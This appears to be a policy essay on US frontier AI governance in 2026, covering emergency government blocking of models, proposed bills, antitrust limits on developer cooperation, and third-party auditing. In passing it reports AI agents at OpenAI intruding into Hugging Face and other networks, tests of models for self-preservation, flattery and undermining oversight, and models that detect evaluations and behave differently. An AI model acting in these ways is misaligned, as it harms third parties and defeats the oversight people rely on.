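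OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it told the government who they were. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. After Fable, government requests were harder to refuse. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread.

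The case shows that a government can stop a model quickly. Anthropic shut off access on the day the letter came, three days after the release. A licensing board or an ordinary lawsuit would have taken far longer. It is less clear that the government stopped the right model. Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that assessing models was CAISI's job. According to Anthropic, CAISI has since tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate, although Anthropic does not say when they reached this view.

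Outsiders also cannot rule out that the decision was arbitrary. At the time, Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled it a risk to the military supply chain in March. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the order as a "standardless export letter" resting on contested facts and personality conflicts. Two weeks later the government also held back a rival's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which counts somewhat against the idea that it was simply punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received an order, and without published criteria it is impossible to tell whether the models or the politics accounted for the difference.

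### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

Hoefer identifies two theories the government might have had in mind. On an incremental-risk theory, it should restrict a model only if the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools do not. On a capability-based theory, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a restriction, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on the incremental-risk theory, because shutting off Fable 5 protects nobody if Haiku 4.5 can write the same code.

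The incremental theory is better at avoiding pointless restrictions, but applying it requires knowing what every other model in the world can do. Waiting for proof may also mean acting after the ability has spread. The capability theory is far easier to apply, though it could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer suspects that agencies will gradually come to favour it because it is easier.

A sensible compromise would use the capability theory for a brief hold and the incremental theory for anything longer. In June this would have let the government suspend Fable 5 over the weekend while somebody ran Amazon's prompts through other models. If Anthropic's results had held up, the suspension would have ended early the next week.

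### What Congress might do

Congress has considered several ways to replace this improvised power. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a broad bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. It led in July to a separate bill on frontier developers, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The measures listed in the sponsors' summary of that bill are ways to find a danger rather than to stop a model. They are risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

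Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a stronger bill in September. According to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block a release. The negotiators had not settled how far that power would go or published any text.

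In October Politico reported that Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers its own draft bill, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises. Outside groups have also published proposals. The most detailed on emergency powers is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The table compares these proposals with the plan OpenAI published in June.

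| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | Trigger and proof | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The sponsors' summary lists no such power | None listed | Uniform national standards |
| Senate draft | The government, with a challenge in federal court | A model "judged unsafe"; standard of proof unsettled | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Overrides some of them |
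| OpenAI's plan | Nobody | A compulsory test, with no power to block | Overrides those on the same risks |
| ARI's plan | Named senior officials, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm | States may be stricter |

Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft covers only the largest developers and would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

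On the published facts, neither of the summer's main cases would have met this test. Much weaker models could produce the code that Fable 5 wrote, and the damage to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. That is the right result for Fable 5 if Anthropic's account is accurate. The result is more worrying for the agents at OpenAI, because the warning signs were serious even though the harm was small. "Imminent" is also hard to apply to AI risks, because a model that could help someone build a weapon may be on sale for a year before anyone tries to use it that way.

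The draft seems narrower than what Anthropic asked for in June. Khan describes that earlier proposal as a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. An Anthropic spokesperson says the bill represents the same proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

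ARI's plan handles the conflict between speed and fairness better. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would then have a short, fixed period to rule, and the order would lapse if it missed the deadline. American courts usually take "substantial evidence" to mean enough for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, which is a fairly modest demand. Under such a law, Commerce could still have shut off Fable 5 on Friday evening, but the order would have ended on Monday evening unless Commerce had gone to court by then.

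Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, may matter as much as the blocking power. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws long before a federal system works, because CAISI would first have to develop tests that do not yet exist, including ways to measure loss of control. For several years, developers would then have fewer duties than they have now. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal tests are ready, or by overriding only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

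The November 2026 elections have made that second approach more likely. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

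None of the proposals had become law by early December. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, so even the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced. The Senate draft will also be harder to pass because Thune and Cruz will be in the minority. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to take over the committee from Cruz and has her own framework. President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need the support of many Republicans.

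A blocking power has some support in both parties. In July the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face attack, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

### How many safe models would a test hold back?

Any government with the power to stop dangerous models will sometimes stop safe ones. Suppose regulators test 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, regulators would stop 1.6 dangerous models, miss 0.4, and hold back 9.8 of the 98 safe ones. Only about one in seven of the models they stop would be dangerous, even though the test is fairly accurate, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones.

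This can still be worthwhile. Let *H* be the average harm that regulators prevent by stopping a dangerous model, and *C* the average cost of holding back a safe one. Leaving aside the cost of the test, the policy pays if

1.6 × *H* > 9.8 × *C*

or, in other words, if *H* is more than about 6.1 times *C*. If holding back a safe model costs society $500 million, *H* has to exceed about $3.1 billion.

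A dangerous model will not necessarily cause a catastrophe, which makes the bar higher than it sounds. If only one dangerous model in a hundred would lead to a disaster, the disaster has to cost more than about $306 billion for the policy to be worthwhile. A severe engineered pandemic would easily exceed that figure, while most cyberattacks would fall far short of it. *H* also includes only harm that the stop prevents. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model three months later, the regulator has gained three months, which help only if somebody uses them to prepare.

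The result depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If 1 in 1,000 models is dangerous, then for every 100 models tested, the same test stops 0.08 dangerous ones and still holds back about 10 safe ones. *H* would then have to be about 125 times *C*.

Regulators can improve these odds by testing the flagged models again. A second test with the same error rates, but independent mistakes, would cut the number of safe models held back from 9.8 to about 1, but also the number of dangerous models stopped from 1.6 to 1.28. In practice, the two tests would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Regulators can also lower *C* by keeping the first hold short. A few days' delay costs much less than a ban, so it requires much weaker evidence.

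### Lessons from drugs and nuclear reactors

American drug law puts the burden on manufacturers to prove that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. Before testing a drug on people, they must also apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days in case the agency objects.

The best-known success of this system came in 1960, when the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The law then let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the agency acted. Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide was dangerous, but she repeatedly found the application incomplete and asked for more data, until doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. If she had needed to prove imminent danger to a judge, as Commerce would under Anthropic's draft, she would almost certainly have lost. The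 case also shows the weakness of letting a product go on sale by default after a deadline, as OpenAI's plan does.

It is harder to say what an AI developer should have to prove than what a drug company should. A drug trial measures the effect of a fixed substance on the sort of patients who will take it. A frontier model has countless uses, its developer keeps changing it, and testers cannot try out the worst outcomes. Drug reviews also commonly take about ten months, while frontier developers release new models every few months. The most useful part of drug law for AI may be the 30-day wait before human trials, because it applies to a product the company is still testing.

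Nuclear licensing starts even earlier, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a reactor before a company builds it and must be satisfied again before it runs. This resembles a licence to train a model, and it makes sense for a machine that could cause a disaster the first time someone switches it on. But the commission can check a reactor's design against well-understood physics, while no comparable theory predicts what a model will be able to do after training.

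Nuclear power also suggests the harm that strict licensing can do. The commission issued no licence to build a new power reactor between 1978 and 2012, though licensing was only part of the reason, since high construction costs and the accident at Three Mile Island also discouraged building. Utilities often built coal plants instead, and pollution from coal kills people every year. A regulator gets blamed for an accident at a plant it approved, but rarely for deaths from the alternative. An AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious, for example about a model that could speed up medical research.

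### Objections to a blocking power

Governments may lack the expertise to use such a power well. In the United States, CAISI already tests frontier models under agreements with the main developers, but Hoefer says the country lacks a published standard that links a test result to a restriction. Staffing is a harder problem, because the companies can pay the same experts more. It is manageable while there are only about five leading developers, and Khan suggests that with so few, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

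The industry might also capture its regulator. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it tests, and Khan warns that an agency which keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. Public consultation and written reasons for each change would make such influence harder to hide, but they would also slow the agency down, which is a serious drawback in this field. ARI would limit the damage by forbidding the regulator to lower the level of safety from one review to the next.

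Large developers could benefit from a costly approval process if it kept new competitors out. The usual answer is to exempt small companies. ARI's plan covers only developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations. Testing fees are unlikely to be decisive for a company of that size, but a long delay could be, because a new company may depend on a single model while an established one has income from other products. Firm deadlines for the regulator would therefore protect newcomers better than low fees.

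The objection about foreign competitors is strong when foreign models can already do the same thing. If the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the code in Amazon's report, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied them very little. The objection is much weaker for an ability that no other model has. Anthropic gave an earlier version of Mythos only to selected organisations in April, so they could strengthen their defences first. A government that delayed such a model would give defenders the same kind of time. The delay would be worth less if a foreign developer, which American law could not stop, was only weeks behind.

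Political abuse is the most serious of these worries, and the Fable 5 case has made it concrete. A president could hold back the models of a company that had criticised him, or favour the customers of one that had not. This danger exists even without a new law, since the government stopped Fable 5 through a private letter, without any AI statute. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. A statute that named the official responsible, required published reasons and sent every order to a court within days would leave less room for abuse than there is now. It would help only if it also stopped officials from using export controls instead when the statute was inconvenient. Anthropic's draft tries to prevent this at other agencies, and it would make Commerce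 go to a judge.

An approval process or withdrawal power limited to products would not cover a model that stays inside the company, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. ARI's plan counts internal use as deployment and would let the government halt development. The government lacked that legal power in July, but even with it, officials would have needed to know that there was something to stop. OpenAI's own security leaders missed the danger on 5 July, and an official with the authority to shut down the tests that day would have had no more reason to do so than they had.

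## Can rival developers check one another?

Peer review would draw on expertise that governments struggle to hire. A government official visiting OpenAI on 5 July would have needed someone to explain the agents' traffic, but an engineer from Anthropic or Google DeepMind might have understood it without help, because those companies run similar tests on similar models.

Competitors also have a selfish reason to check one another well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation. Careful developers would suffer for a careless one's mistake, so each benefits from making the others more careful.

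Rivalry causes problems too. An inspector who learns how a competitor trains its models could copy the method. Companies that take turns inspecting each other may be lenient to avoid a harsh report in return. Or a company could exaggerate a danger to keep a rival's product off the market. Anthropic says the order that shut down Fable 5 in June followed a finding by researchers at Amazon, which also develops models. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, so Amazon probably had no wish to hurt Anthropic. A rival without a stake would have had more to gain from reporting the same finding.

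### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best precedent for peer review comes from nuclear power. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio, and the operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, but the operators at Three Mile Island never learned of the lesson and made the same mistake. The accident turned the public against every utility with a reactor, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

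Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes permanent staff and people on loan from other utilities. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. They then brief the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

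INPO shares the ratings with the utilities' chief executives but not with the public. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed them how each plant had scored. A chief executive with a bad score sat among people whose businesses his plant was putting at risk. A bad score could also cost money, because the utilities' mutual insurer takes the ratings into account.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read INPO's reports and relies on INPO to accredit training programmes. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold from the public the reports INPO gave it voluntarily. Confidentiality helps plant staff speak frankly, but it also means outsiders have to trust that INPO is fair.

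Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had complained for years about Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, without much effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left within months. Rees, who compares the commission to a gorilla in the closet, argues that INPO can persuade a reluctant utility partly because the utility knows the commission will step in if persuasion fails.

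### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran far better after 1979. They produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns, which often follow a mistake or a fault, fell from about seven a year per reactor to less than one.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some poor plants closed, which raised the average. Commercial incentives changed too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in a 2012 study that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a rise of about 10% in plants' operating performance, mainly through fewer and shorter outages. Catherine Hausman's 2014 study of plants that changed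 owners under deregulation found no sign that safety got worse, and some signs that it improved. INPO keeps its ratings secret, so researchers cannot easily test whether plants improved after a bad rating. Rees traces how INPO's pressure changed particular plants. This is decent evidence that the pressure sometimes worked, but it doesn't show how much INPO achieved overall.

These figures also measure everyday reliability, which is only a rough guide to the chance of a meltdown. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without one. If meltdowns occur at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in 4,000 is

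e^(−4,000*r*)

This falls below 5% only if *r* is above about 1 in 1,300. So by the usual statistical standard, 4,000 reactor-years without a meltdown cannot rule out that rate, which would mean a meltdown about every 14 years in a fleet of 95 reactors. The true rate may well be much lower, but the absence of meltdowns cannot prove that it is.

There was at least one near miss. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while INPO and the commission were inspecting the plant.

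### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's self-regulation did worse. In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers responded with Responsible Care, which their trade association adopted in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. For most of the 1990s the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

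Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that about 3,600 plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size and line of business. This let them separate the members' progress from improvements across the whole industry.

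Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

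Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicate this. One estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%, and the other that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. An accident is expensive for the company and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on the neighbours. If that explains the difference, self-regulation may help most with failures that would hurt the developer itself, and less with the intrusions of 2026, which mostly harmed other people.

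### What AI developers lack

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Regular visits by INPO staff and other utilities | No compulsory outside visits | Occasional tests of each other's models |
| Penalty for poor work | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, and a regulator able to close the plant | No explicit penalty | No agreed penalty |
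| Competition between members | Weak in the 1980s | Strong | Very strong |
| Standards | Detailed | Broad codes | None that all developers accept |
| Staying out | Practically impossible | Easy | Easy |

The most important gap is probably the lack of a penalty, which a government with the power to stop a model could supply. Competition is harder to deal with. When INPO began, most utilities sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by showing each other how they worked. In 2011, the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies had more reason to guard their secrets.

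Even bitter rivals can agree to inspect each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build better ones, but an inspector reading through a developer's training environments would probably learn something useful about training models. A permanent body with its own staff would reduce that risk, especially if it barred staff from joining a competitor soon afterwards, though it would also start to resemble a third-party auditor.

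### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each gave the other access through its developer API, with some of the usual outer safeguards relaxed.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, cooperation with misuse, attempts at self-preservation, and the ability to undermine human oversight. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Anthropic's models to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. But the reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in most of the tests.

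When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models followed a system's standing instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but gave more wrong answers.

The companies do not seem to have gone easy on each other, since the results embarrassed both. But the exercise was much more limited than an INPO visit. Neither company inspected the other's security, training methods or records of internal tests, and neither could make the other fix anything. They also did not try to measure how much the models could help with the most dangerous tasks. The tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released three weeks before the results came out.

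An exchange like this would have been of little use against the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was unreleased and the most important warning signs were in OpenAI's network. Engineers from another company would have needed to see the logs and ask OpenAI's staff how they interpreted them.

The exchange also depended on goodwill, and a company that can withdraw access at any time can avoid an inspection it expects to fail. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging a breach of its terms of service, though it said access for safety testing would continue.

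### Sharing warnings

Developers find it easier to share what they know about dangers than to check one another. They do this mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Just Security, a law and policy journal, also lists Amazon and Meta as members. In March 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The forum doesn't inspect its members or publish ratings of them, so it does only one part of INPO's job, which is passing on lessons from one member's accidents to the others.

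One developer's disclosure can help a rival find its own problems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found intrusions by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. If OpenAI had understood and shared the warning signs in May, Anthropic might have started looking two months earlier.

By mid-September OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines. Discussing cooperation falls short of letting a competitor inspect the company.

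### What competition law allows

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some, such as price-fixing, outright and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains how these rules are likely to apply to AI developers.

- A company can slow or stop its own work if it decides to do so independently.
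- Companies can generally share technical details of vulnerabilities, misuse, incidents and defences, provided they keep prices, costs and business plans out of it. The best official support is a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on sharing information about cyber threats.
- Joint testing can be lawful if it is reasonably necessary for safety, though this depends on the details.
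- An agreement to delay releases or slow training is much riskier, because it could amount to competitors agreeing to limit what they produce.

So the 2025 exchange was probably safe, and an AI version of INPO could be too. But if the leading developers jointly persuaded cloud companies to stop serving a rival that had failed an inspection, the rival could call it a boycott, so developers would struggle to create strong penalties by themselves. aicentral also warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its competitors can release their models.

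Companies have few ways to confirm in advance that antitrust law allows them to cooperate. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. According to Just Security, getting an opinion from either agency often takes months, and a federal law that partially protects joint research generally suits formal contracts better than urgent cooperation. In September, Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward promised a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, but guidance would not stop a private company from suing.

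### The exemption developers want

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Dario Amodei, in his September essay, asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Lehane said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Amodei had an agreed slowdown in mind. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

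Here the law conflicts with efforts to solve the competition problem. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If each company waits for the others, an agreement may be the only way for any of them to stop.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would allow such agreements by exempting two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information or help on serious risks, such as weapons, loss of control and theft by foreign adversaries. They could also agree to delay or limit training, testing or release, if they first told the Justice Department in writing what the risk was and how far the restriction would go.

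The bill requires notice but not approval, and sets no waiting period or maximum length for a delay. It would keep the notices secret from the public. The bill lists conduct that remains illegal, including price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but this list limits only the exemption for sharing information. An agreed delay would instead have to serve the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with no more than an insubstantial part serving any other purpose. The companies would have to prove this if sued. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

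That test could make the exemption hard to use. Suppose three developers agree to hold back their next models for six months. Each saves money on training and keeps selling its current model without competing against a better one. Even if they sincerely want time for safety work, a court would have to decide whether those commercial advantages were also part of the agreement's purpose, and a cautious lawyer might advise against signing because of that uncertainty.

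Opponents think even this goes too far. In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he would never agree to let three or four of the world's most powerful companies "collude together", according to a Politico report reproduced in Mark (2026), *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. Later that month he objected to the companies helping to write their own rules and said they should pay for the harm their agents cause, MeriTalk reported. Ted Cruz told developers they should simply stop if they were about to destroy the world.

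FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is suspicious because the companies want both new regulation and an exemption, which together could shut out newcomers. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian developer Cohere, one of the smaller competitors that might lose out, made a similar complaint. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

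Kanter's argument is strong for shared warnings and joint tests, which make up most of peer review. It is weaker for an agreed pause, where the legal risk is real. Cruz is right that any company may stop on its own, but it would then be at a disadvantage while its rivals carried on. The fear of a cartel is reasonable, since outsiders could not easily tell a pause for safety from one that protected profits, especially if the notice was secret.

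Supporters have tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, but Congress was still working on the bill at the start of December. An existing law on sharing cyber threat information, which has its own antitrust exemption, expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it. The House version of the defence bill would extend it until 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

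A government-ordered pause would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying an order instead of making a deal with its competitors. So senators who reject the exemption but want developers to be able to slow down together have good reason to support a blocking power.

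## Can outside auditors be independent of the companies that pay them?

An outside auditor has no competing model to protect, so developers can show it things they would hide from a rival. But the developer usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose a client, and there are very few other frontier developers that could replace it.

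### What an outsider can check

People use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding security flaws or helping with a biological weapon. The evaluator needs the model itself, preferably a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it. An evaluator who disagrees with the company about the danger can warn a government, or publish the results if the contract allows it.

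A compliance audit checks whether the company followed its safety plan. The auditor needs internal records, unredacted documents and conversations with staff; access to the model is of little use. If the plan requires a committee to approve each release, the auditor asks for the minutes. An auditor who finds a breach reports it, and where the plan is legally binding, an attorney general can sue.

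In an adequacy review, the reviewer judges whether the plan is good enough. This requires the test results, the internal records and a standard to judge them against. Without this review, a company could pass every compliance audit with a plan that commits it to almost nothing. ARI would let private bodies check compliance but never adequacy, because how much protection the public needs is a policy question. Reviewers can criticise a weak plan today, but American state law sets no minimum that plans must meet.

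An outsider doing any of these jobs has little power over the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paid auditors comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

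The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, and the others carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- Each plant got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
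- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The old system was largely corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Some auditors worked under both the old and new systems at the same time, and they were more honest about the plants in the new one. So the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring better auditors.

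The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move the median plant to about the 42nd percentile, a useful but modest improvement. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could close them.

The researchers tested the changes as a package, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. In a second experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same team randomly assigned extra visits by the regulator's own inspectors to plants in Gujarat, doubling the rate of visits. Compliance rose only slightly, which suggests that extra visits alone do little.

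### How far the result carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives probably carries over well from dye makers to language model developers, though the remedy is harder to copy. A company that picks its own auditor will tend to prefer a lenient one in either industry.

Re-checking worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same chimney. A second evaluator could similarly re-check a capability evaluation if the developer saves the exact version that the first evaluator tested. A second auditor can also read the same internal records. But there is no correct measurement to compare an adequacy review against, so a regulator could not easily tell a lenient reviewer from one who sincerely thought the plan was sound.

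Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors, and ARI says that no healthy market for them exists yet. A random draw from a short list might pick an auditor that lacks the skill for the job. The small number of developers is also a problem. If an auditor worked only for the five leading developers and earned the same from each, losing one client would cut its income by 20%.

Central payment does not prevent honest mistakes by AI auditors. The auditors in Gujarat generally could have found out the truth, but an AI evaluator may test a model carefully and still miss a dangerous ability, for instance because the model detects the test and behaves differently.

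Finally, the plants cleaned up because a regulator with real powers was reading the reports. Without such a regulator, honest audits of an AI developer would still inform the public, but there would be less reason to expect the developer to change.

ARI's plan includes most of the Gujarat design. Developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and auditors would have to rotate. Government examiners would do all the examinations at first. Later, each developer would be examined by both the government and an accredited auditor that the developer chose. If enough good auditors emerged, the government would assign a second private auditor in place of its own examiners, but would still do some of the examinations itself. A large difference between two assessments would trigger a review.

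That gradual approach seems right, because developers would be the only customers in a private market built too early. The laws American states passed in 2026 rely on a private market from the start.

### Illinois and California

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the findings.

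The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises without taking copies or notes, which protects trade secrets but slows large audits. The report must explain any material departure from the rules and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General is also entitled only to a redacted version.

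The enrolled text of the Illinois act limits the audit to the section on safety plans, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and leaves out the section on reporting incidents. The auditor could still check whether the company followed its own procedure for handling incidents, because the safety plan has to contain one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the whole act.

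The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, so the auditor has no duty to judge whether the plan is good. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result but, unlike the Gujarat reforms, lets the developer choose the auditor. The audit clause doesn't require rotation, central payment or re-checks. An auditor who wants to be hired again in 2029 therefore has an incentive to write a favorable report.

California took a different route. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026, and neither makes a frontier developer undergo an audit.

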